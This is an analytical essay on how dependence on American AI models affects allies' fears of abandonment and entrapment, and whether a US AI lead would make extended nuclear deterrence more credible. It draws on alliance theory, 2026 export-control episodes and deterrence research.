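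Snyder thought the dilemma was milder when two superpowers dominate, as in the Cold War. Western Europe depended on American protection. The United States did not need European armies for its own defence, but it was unlikely to walk away because it wanted to keep Western Europe out of Soviet hands. American allies can take some comfort from the same reasoning in AI, since Washington would strongly object to Germany or Japan running public services on Huawei chips. But this American interest protects them only against a complete break, because a patron can withhold a model for a few weeks without losing an ally.

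Scholars usually expect strong allies to worry about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that weak allies can fear both more than strong allies do, because they can do less to prevent either. In the late 1950s, Japan feared that the American bases it hosted would draw it into an American conflict with the Soviet Union or China. Its security treaty gave it no way to influence what the Americans did.

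### Morrow's trade

The political scientist James Morrow explained in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) why weak states accept such terms. In an unequal alliance, the strong partner provides security and the weak one gives up autonomy in return. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* gives Morrow's definitions. Security is a state's ability to preserve the parts of the status quo it likes, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. A weak state might give up autonomy by hosting bases or letting the strong partner influence its policies.

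Morrow tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, and expected unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones. When one of two equal allies grows stronger, they have to renegotiate who gets what. In an unequal alliance, the weaker ally might host a naval base for its patron. The base is worth about as much to the patron even if the host grows stronger, so the bargain survives.

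But Morrow also predicted that a state whose military capabilities grow will demand more autonomy from its partner. If AI makes the United States much stronger, its allies should therefore expect it to ask for more, such as tighter export controls, fewer Chinese suppliers or a say in who runs their data centres.

Japan's experience suggests that an ally may not avoid this by making itself more useful. Miyaoka shows that Japan's military spending has risen in most decades since the 1960s and that its forces have taken on wider duties alongside the Americans. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards the cost of the American forces mostly grew. One possible reason is that the bases also protect Japan, so its government had less interest in getting them back.

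### What AI dependence changes

Allies depended on each other's software long before they rented language models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia's Fight for Algorithmic Sovereignty* gives the example of Australia's F-35 fighters, which rely on mission data files that the United States manages and Australia can't modify on its own. With a rented model, the whole system runs on someone else's computers.

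Reliance on a partner's AI makes abandonment quicker and easier to contemplate. A patron needs months to withdraw an army, and everyone will see the withdrawal as a breach. It can cut off access to a model in an evening and restore it later, while the alliance formally continues. A government that would never consider leaving NATO might cut off an ally's access over a single software flaw.

An invented example shows how AI dependence affects an ally's choice. The ally can side with its patron loosely, moderately or closely, and would lose 100 units if entrapped. The last three columns give its expected loss under different assumptions about abandonment.

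| How closely it sides with its patron | Chance of abandonment | Chance of entrapment | Loss if abandonment costs 100 | Loss if abandonment costs 300 | Loss if abandonment costs 300 and its chance is always 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 30% | 2% | 32 | 92 | 47 |
| Moderately | 15% | 8% | 23 | 53 | 53 |
| Closely | 10% | 18% | 28 | 48 | 63 |

When the loss from abandonment is 100, the ally does best with a moderate commitment. If it comes to depend on its patron's AI and the loss rises to 300, it should move closer and accept more risk of entrapment. This holds only if loyalty lowers the chance of being abandoned. If the patron treats close and distant partners alike, as in the last column, moving closer only raises the risk of entrapment, so the ally should loosen its ties.

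The American order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, resembled the last column. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out that the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. It gave allies reason to doubt that loyalty would protect their access, though one order is not a settled policy.

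### What allied governments said and did

Some public reactions were furious. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, accused Washington of treating Europe as an enemy. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it relies too heavily on particular models. The British and Belgian governments also expressed concern. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

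France made the first concrete announcement. On 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country would adopt an AI model based on technology from Mistral, the French developer. He also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American software firm Palantir. An intelligence agency can hardly choose a new supplier in four days, so France had almost certainly been preparing that change before the order gave Lecornu a good moment to announce it.

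The larger European and Canadian commitments are also hard to credit to the order, because the EU's sovereignty package, its gigafactory plans and the Canadian-German alliance all came before it. Only the September funding for LawZero and the European Future AI Initiative in December came late enough to be responses. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. Many of them were clearly pursuing such projects before the order, though it may have strengthened their resolve.

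Japan had been trying to get closer to American AI. In May its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called the search for software flaws a "race against time" because of the threat from Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026). On 2 June the finance minister announced that the government and several Japanese financial institutions had gained access to the model, Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported. The order came ten days later but left Anthropic's older models online, so Japan probably kept its new access.

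Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. One would expect this of states that fear abandonment and still think loyalty helps, though they gave up little by joining.

One reason for the gap between words and money is that the order did little immediate harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. It also correctly predicted that access would return.

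The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned against downplaying the episode and mentioned two earlier cutoffs. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. More recently, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services when the United States imposed sanctions on him. Guillou's case is arguably the better warning for allies, since France, unlike Venezuela, is an ally of the United States.

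### Ankara and London

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the United States lifted the order. European governments wanted access to models that can find and exploit software flaws, and Washington was deciding which governments would get it. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Before the summit, Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO needed to adapt because AI was fundamentally changing the threats it faced.

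NATO's founding treaty commits its members to "mutual aid" in building up their capacity to resist attack, but it doesn't oblige them to share a particular weapon or program, so the allies had no clause to appeal to. Snyder sometimes used "abandonment" in the narrow sense of breaking a specific alliance obligation, and by that standard the United States had not abandoned anybody. That distinction wouldn't help an ally that lost a tool its banks and power companies needed.

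On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official also gave a more practical reason, which was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

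The report appeared two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Washington had therefore reportedly dropped the request by November, when the think tank IPPR cited it as a sign of Britain's weak position.

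A short delay may not matter much. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months at hacking, so if the British had to wait a month, they would still have about five months before attackers could download something similar. But the request put one of America's closest intelligence partners behind American users as a matter of policy, and Britain had no agreed limit on how long it might wait.

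### A deal over allies' heads

Allies can worry about both a patron's quarrels and its reconciliations. Japan may fear being dragged into a war if the United States takes a hard line with China, or being left worse off if the two reach an agreement. In July 1971, for example, President Nixon announced a visit to China, and the Japanese prime minister, whose government had supported the American policy of isolating Beijing, learned of it only shortly before the broadcast.

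After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so other governments had to guess what they might include.

Those announcements take nothing away from allies. A channel for incidents would even help Japan and South Korea, which are close enough to China to suffer if a misunderstanding led to war. The more plausible danger is that Washington and Beijing agree to stop powerful AI from spreading. They could decide that nobody should publish the weights of models above a certain ability. That might be sensible, but it would remove the open-weight models that many middle powers count on as a substitute if they lose access to American ones.

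The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a fair comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of it between themselves, and it let them keep their nuclear weapons while West Germany promised never to acquire any. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, likened the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West Germany still signed in 1969, after winning assurances about its civilian nuclear industry.

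Allies can also gain from a deal they did not negotiate. The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached at the end of October 2025 helped restart the Nexperia chip shipments that China had blocked. Europe's car factories benefited, but the Netherlands had needed an American president to help settle its dispute with China.

### Chip tools and Chinese retaliation

The clearest case so far of something like entrapment in AI involves chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them to China. The controls would have achieved much less if China could buy equivalent machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan, so Washington pressed both governments to impose similar controls. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced machines took effect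 in September.

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use these metals in chips, radar and fibre optics, and China produced nearly all the world's newly refined gallium. Beijing cited national security, but most observers saw the measure as retaliation. It applied to buyers everywhere, so a contest that the United States had escalated left European and Japanese companies worried about their supplies.

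The damage was limited, though. China's outright ban on sales of the two metals in December 2024 applied only to the United States. ASML kept selling older machines to China, which accounted for more than a third of its sales that year.

Whether this was entrapment is debatable. Both governments had their own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army, and Japan feels more threatened by China than the Netherlands does. Morrow's idea of a trade fits at least as well, since the two countries gave up some freedom over their exports and in return the United States exempted them from a December 2024 rule that extended its own controls to some foreign-made equipment.

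Export controls tighten a little at a time, so allies don't face one clear decision, as they usually do when asked to join a war. Each new request looks too small to justify a quarrel with a patron. In September 2024, for example, the Dutch extended their rules to two older ASML machines. If the United States saw its lead in AI as decisive, it would have more reason to keep asking for tighter controls, and the countries with the most useful chipmaking machines would face the most pressure.

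### Less time to object

AI could also increase the risk of entrapment in an actual war by leaving allies less time to consult. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg 2020) describes an American exercise in which a satellite detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically directed another sensor to look more closely. AI then chose the best available weapon and sent the ship's position to a destroyer. This was much faster than it would have been without AI.

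Allied governments often disagree about whether to attack and need time to compromise. If AI-assisted intelligence shows that an enemy is about to move its missile launchers out of their bases, the allies may have to decide before the launchers disperse, and the partner that owns the system will probably understand the situation first. An ally that hesitates could find that this partner has already attacked from a base on the ally's territory.

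This is a problem for safeguards that allies already have. When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in 1960, partly because Japan feared entrapment, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before using bases in Japan for combat operations elsewhere. That promise protects Japan much less if the consultation lasts ten minutes. The two governments could decide in advance which operations Japan would accept, but they cannot foresee every crisis.

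Public opinion may make agreement harder. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany might therefore forbid the United States to use such weapons from their territory. But the survey is several years old and measured attitudes in peacetime.

Faster operations can also make allies fear abandonment. Allies without military AI may be unable to keep up, leaving the few that have it to do most of the fighting. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons, and the work fell to a small number of allies. A patron that repeatedly fights almost alone may start to doubt the value of its allies. An enemy could also use AI to fake a video of an allied leader questioning the alliance, and in a crisis even a few hours of doubt might matter.

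### How often are allies trapped?

Most research suggests that entrapment in war is rare. In *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, the political scientist Tongfi Kim (2011) distinguished entrapment, in which an ally's reckless behaviour drags a state into war, from cases in which an alliance obliges a state to fight. Kim argued that states avoid entrapment largely by writing conditions into their treaties. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought a war because its promise to an ally had emboldened that ally to behave aggressively.

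In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948. He found only five possible cases of entanglement over 65 years in which the United States had more than 60 allies: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those cases, the United States had other important motives or carefully limited its help. Allies held the United States back from escalating in at least four other cases.

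These results are reassuring mainly for Washington, because they concern the risk that weaker allies might drag a superpower into war. The allies worry that the superpower will drag them into one, and Beckley's evidence is less comforting about that. He found many cases in which American policymakers were the main advocates of intervention and pressed reluctant allies to join. He also counted seven cases in which the United States broke a security commitment or restrained an ally from attacking someone else. Tongfi Kim observed that a weak ally has little control over its partner but still faces the consequences of what the partner does.

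Weak allies can limit their involvement. In the Gulf War of 1991, Japan contributed money but no combat troops. In 1954 and 1955, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to get Chinese Nationalist forces off the disputed islands near China's coast. Peh and colleagues find that South Korea behaved similarly during three crises between the United States and North Korea. It consulted the Americans, sought support from other countries and offered the North incentives to negotiate, while still showing that it valued the alliance.

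All these methods take weeks or months. An ally would have that much time to argue over an export control or a slow build-up of forces, but perhaps not over an AI-assisted strike. The historical record gives good reason to doubt that AI will often drag allies into wars, but that record comes from crises in which governments had time to talk.

Allies currently have more reason to fear abandonment than entrapment. Between June and September 2026, the United States twice restricted allies' access to models, though it relented within a few weeks both times. The costs of following American chip policy have been real but bearable, and no ally has yet fought a war because of an AI system.

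### What would reassure allies?

Britain has reportedly lobbied for a list of trusted countries that would get access to future American models. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues for a similar arrangement that would give trusted allies priority access to the most powerful models. Such a list would partly restore the link between loyalty and access that the June order broke. In the invented example, it would give the ally a reason to move closer again.

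But a list would also make it easier to punish a single country. A president could remove Denmark from it during a dispute over Greenland and leave everyone else connected. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues more generally that access that depends on bargaining is a risk rather than a strategy, at least for the most critical systems.

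A list would therefore reassure allies more if it came with rules for removing a country. For instance, Washington could keep the right to suspend individual users at once if it suspected theft or hacking, but promise 90 days' notice before cutting off a whole country. That would give a government time to move to another model without paying for a rushed switch. A president could still break the promise, but doing so would do some damage to America's reputation.

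An ally could still lose access to a model that runs on computers on its own soil. The French AI and Digital Council thinks data centres in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations but would not stop an American company from switching off its service. An ally would be safer if it held a working copy of the model and could run it without the company's permission. Developers would worry about the model being stolen, and the copy would gradually fall behind newer models, but the copy would cover the first few months after a cutoff.

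Mutual dependence might work better than promises. AI Frontiers points out that American developers are short of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. If Europe could supply large amounts of power and data-centre space, American companies would have more reason to oppose cutting Europe off, since that could put their own access to this capacity at risk. But Europe would first need a lot of American chips, and Japan's experience suggests that a useful ally doesn't necessarily regain its autonomy.

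The June order also showed that Anthropic relies on foreign engineers to build its models, a dependence diplomats seldom mention. AI Frontiers argued at the time that keeping the order in force would be like telling the company to stop developing new models. The engineers' governments can't easily use this as a threat, because most of the engineers work in the United States by choice. But Anthropic's reliance on them gave Washington a reason to relent that was unrelated to pleasing its allies.

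Shared testing would improve an ally's understanding of a model more than its access to it. If British or Japanese experts could examine a model before its release, their governments would know what to expect and could warn hospitals and power companies to repair their systems. They would also have less reason to suspect the United States of hiding something. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, recommends joint reviews through the existing network of national AI safety institutes. After the leaks, the Obama administration declassified many documents and set new limits on spying, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on data transfers.

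The United States could test a model first and still guarantee its allies a chance to test it. A written agreement could let allied institutes begin when Washington's 30-day review period ended, or sooner if the American tests found nothing alarming. Without such an agreement, another request from the White House could stop the British tests again.

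## Does a decisive AI lead make a promise to defend allies more believable?

Losing military protection would hurt an ally far more than losing access to an AI model for a few weeks. More than 30 countries rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Using such a promise to deter attacks on an ally is called *extended deterrence*. A large AI lead could make the promise more believable if it made the United States itself harder to hurt.

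### New York for Paris

Few people doubt that a nuclear power would retaliate if someone destroyed its cities. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling dealt with the harder question of why it would risk those cities to protect an ally's. In 1961, French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. He doubted it, and France was already building its own nuclear force.

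The patron's cities are at risk because its rival has *second-strike forces*, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and then retaliate. They include submarines at sea and missiles on trucks that keep moving. Let V be the value to the patron of defending its ally, *p* the chance that the rival's retaliation gets through, and D the damage it would do. The promise is credible if:

V > *p* × D

Suppose V is 10 and D is 100. If *p* is 0.5, the expected damage is 50 and the promise is not credible. If *p* is 0.05, the expected damage is 5 and the promise is credible. The expected damage equals V when *p* is 0.1.

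The Cold War gives this reasoning some support. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, notes that Europeans worried more about American promises after Sputnik showed in 1957 that Soviet missiles could reach America. Western Europe mattered as much to Washington as before, but defending it had become more dangerous.

Successive American governments tried three remedies. They stationed troops in allied countries, acquired ways of fighting short of all-out nuclear war, and tried to limit the damage an enemy could do to the United States. Schelling explained that even the small garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army, helped because Washington could hardly have ignored its soldiers' deaths.

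A patron can also take steps that merely risk nuclear war. If a step has a chance *r* of leading to nuclear war, the patron should be willing to take it when V exceeds *r* × *p* × D. With *p* at 0.5, it could accept a risk of up to 20%. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

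A rival that valued the disputed territory at 30, and was certain to suffer damage of 100 in a nuclear war, would accept a risk of war of up to 30%, which is more than the patron would accept. If AI cut *p* to 0.3, the patron would accept up to 33%. An AI lead could therefore strengthen a promise well before it made the patron safe. But neither government would know the other's limit, and both might keep raising the risk.

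### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could undermine second-strike forces in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They describe three ways to do it: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

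Submarines are the hardest to destroy. The oceans are vast, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But searching even part of an ocean would take a huge number of underwater drones, and the defender could mislead them by playing recordings of submarines through loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to destroy every submarine.

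Missile trucks are easier for AI to find, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software could greatly narrow the search. But a country can counter this cheaply by hanging netting over its roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

Destroying all of a rival's launchers is hard even with a high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the patron has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The patron would destroy all 100 only 37% of the time, so *p* would be 63%. To get *p* just below the 10% threshold, it would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher.

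A patron might also settle for reducing D, though scholars disagree about whether that would be enough. Many academics think that even a tenth of Russian or Chinese weapons would do such terrible damage that stopping the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the example, if losing 20 cities counts as damage of 100, losing two counts as 10, which equals the ally's value. Whether a president would accept that exchange is a political judgment that no AI system can settle.

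### Missile defence and command networks

A missile from Russia or China would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach the United States in about half an hour. AI could help predict its path and tell warheads from decoys. But the rival has a strong incentive to hide or falsify the software's training data, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

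Cyberattack is the most uncertain of the three. It could delay an order to launch while the attacker hunted for weapons, but it can't destroy a bunker 700 metres underground. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real network without revealing the attack. As a precaution against losing its leaders, Britain has each missile submarine carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain what to do if the country has been destroyed.

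Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could still overcome these obstacles. On this view, disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. Missile defence favours the attacker if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. A leader that could build interceptors for $100,000 would have the advantage, and could also afford large fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

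Pimpale's own figures suggest that costs would fall less than tenfold. Research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending at two American rocket companies, so if AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale expects some of this, because testing and research account for most of the price of certain components, but it is a lot to assume when rockets and satellites still have to be manufactured.

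Fearon doubts that cheaper hardware would be enough to make a disarming strike feasible. Thousands of machines and people would have to work correctly at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the strike. With no data from real attempts, even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, and a president would have to risk American cities on that estimate. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection.

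Fearon and Winter-Levy are more convincing about the next few years. A lead of a few months in AI models can't produce tens of thousands of interceptors, and a rival would see them being launched into orbit. Software that finds launchers in data the United States already collects is a more immediate concern, because it could improve quickly without any visible construction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very fast progress could create a dangerous period before the other side adapted.

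### Why allies might not feel safer

A rival that feared for its second-strike forces would try to restore them. In the example, the patron needed a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers to make its promise credible. If the rival built another 100, *p* would rise from about 10% to 18% and the promise would no longer be credible. China has the industry to do this. The Arms Control Association reports that new missile fields and silos have added 350 launchers to China's land-based forces, although the Pentagon estimated that its warhead stockpile was still in the low 600s.

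Russia has worked on weapons that avoid missile defences altogether, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes the missile's effect on stability as ambiguous, because it could make Russian retaliation more certain, but launching it early to keep it safe could look like the start of an attack.

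A frightened government could also make its weapons easier to launch, by planning to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack or by letting local commanders decide. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to start retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments in which automation may have made nuclear threats more credible because it left people with less control.

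The danger of automation is that a system could act on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the report was a mistake. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a study of AI in nuclear systems, countries that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to take such risks with automation. By that reasoning, an American AI lead would weaken that trust in the countries that American allies fear most, and so encourage them to take these risks.

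Allies would also remain exposed to weapons that can't reach America. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a shield over California would not protect it. An ally in this position might worry that its patron had become too willing to fight. The chapter *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that allies may respond to a credible guarantee by setting limits on the patron or seeking nuclear weapons themselves. The political scientist Lauren Sukin found some support for this in a survey of South Koreans, published in 2020.

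If the United States could suddenly track Chinese missile trucks, it would want to keep this secret, because China could respond with netting and decoys. But a secret ability can't deter China or reassure Japan. Showing allies the evidence would help them judge the promise, but a leak could make the ability less useful.

A safer patron may also care less about its allies. During the Cold War the United States defended Western Europe partly to keep its industry out of Soviet hands. If AI made America secure and rich by itself, V could fall. In the example, if V dropped from 10 to 4, the promise would not be believable even with *p* at 0.05. Chips may keep V higher for now, since American AI companies need Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But Taiwan has no American defence treaty, and factories in Arizona could gradually reduce this dependence.

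### What the record says about guarantees

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to protect another from a threatened attack. The defender succeeded in 31 of them (57%). Close economic, political and military ties between defender and ally were the best sign of success, and nuclear weapons made only a marginal difference. In a later study of 58 cases, Huth found that forces able to reach the fighting quickly mattered more than a defender's long-term strength.

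Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein disputed the sample in 1990. They thought only about ten of the 54 cases were genuine attempts at deterrence, because in many of the rest they found no evidence that the supposed attacker intended to attack or that the supposed defender had tried to stop it. That leaves too few cases to draw confident statistical conclusions.

A second group of studies avoids this problem by looking beyond crises. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014) used data on nuclear weapons stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. Countries with a formal alliance with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, but hosting that power's nuclear weapons did not reduce the risk further. Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was particularly weak.

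Stationing weapons abroad may still reassure the host. In a dissertation on where the United States put its nuclear weapons, Sorg found evidence that it used them to assure allies and keep its sphere of influence, but did not find evidence that it placed them according to the needs of extended deterrence. However, Narang observes that researchers can't see what allied governments believe, so a minister's praise for the alliance is weak evidence of the ally's confidence.

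Matthew Kroenig (2013) tested whether nuclear superiority helps, using 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. This is the most direct evidence that an American advantage would strengthen American promises. Critics object that 20 crises are few and that several observations from the same crisis are not independent. States also choose which crises to enter, so the stronger side may have won because it picked disputes it cared about more.

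In the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour. Threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. The two results are partly compatible, because most of those threats were not between nuclear powers, and forcing a concession is harder than preventing an attack. Still, having nuclear weapons at all seems to help so little that a larger arsenal is unlikely to win disputes reliably.

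Researchers have no case of a patron that used AI to escape retaliation. The closest parallel is the early Cold War, when few Soviet weapons could reach America. The United States formed most of its main alliances in those years, including NATO in 1949, but a single period can't show whether its own safety made its promises more believable. The evidence suggests that treaties and close ties make promises more believable than weapons do. Albessard (2026) makes a similar argument about current policy: more weapons aimed at Chinese and Russian nuclear forces would cause instability without strengthening extended deterrence, because the main problem is allies' fear of abandonment. The Atlantic Council disagrees and wants larger forces and better missile defences. If Albessard is right, a president's threat to annex Greenland can reduce allies' trust in American promises by more than a new missile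 shield can restore.

### What allies can do instead

West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered nuclear weapons or began work on them between the 1950s and the 1970s. American guarantees helped persuade them to stop. According to the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in June 2026 that this arrangement is breaking down and that vulnerable countries may soon rush to build their own arsenals.

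The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* replies that the United States still keeps around 100 nuclear bombs in Europe and has no plan to remove them. The Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence, but Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, promised NATO ministers that the United States would keep providing it.

South Korea has the liveliest debate about acquiring nuclear weapons. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, about three-quarters of respondents supported having them, though President Lee Jae-myung has opposed the idea. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning discussions, and South Korea repeated its commitment not to build a bomb. South Korean leaders have also asked about *nuclear sharing*, the NATO arrangement under which allied aircraft would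 drop American bombs in a war if the American president authorised it.

Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, since it has advanced nuclear and rocket industries, but its memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki makes doing so politically harder. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In response, the government reaffirmed its policy of not having them.

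Europeans can also turn to France and Britain, which have their own nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed in 2025 to coordinate more closely, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and hold exercises with several allies. But De Gaulle's question now applies to France. France can do little to stop Russian missiles, so *p* is close to 1, and its promise to defend Warsaw would meet the simple condition only if France valued Poland more than its own cities. France does have an advantage over the United States, because it is on the same continent and would find a Russian victory harder to ignore.

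Lawfare describes public debates in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands about national or shared nuclear weapons, and reports that Poland has signalled it may eventually need its own programme. But Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) cites polls showing significant opposition in several European countries.

Many allies are buying accurate conventional missiles instead, which van Hooft considers the most concrete result of their doubts. These missiles let an ally retaliate without waiting for Washington, and they don't violate any nuclear treaty. They also make crises harder to interpret, because a strike on a radar or command post might be the start of an attack on nuclear forces. An ally that later wanted nuclear weapons would already have missiles to deliver them.

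AI makes a small new arsenal less attractive. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have about a 90% chance of destroying all ten of a new nuclear power's launchers, compared with 37% for a country with 100 launchers. South Korea might deter North Korea with a few weapons but still be vulnerable to China, if Chinese AI became good at finding them. Submarines would be safer, but they take many years to build, and an enemy that learned of the programme would have a reason to attack before the submarines were ready.
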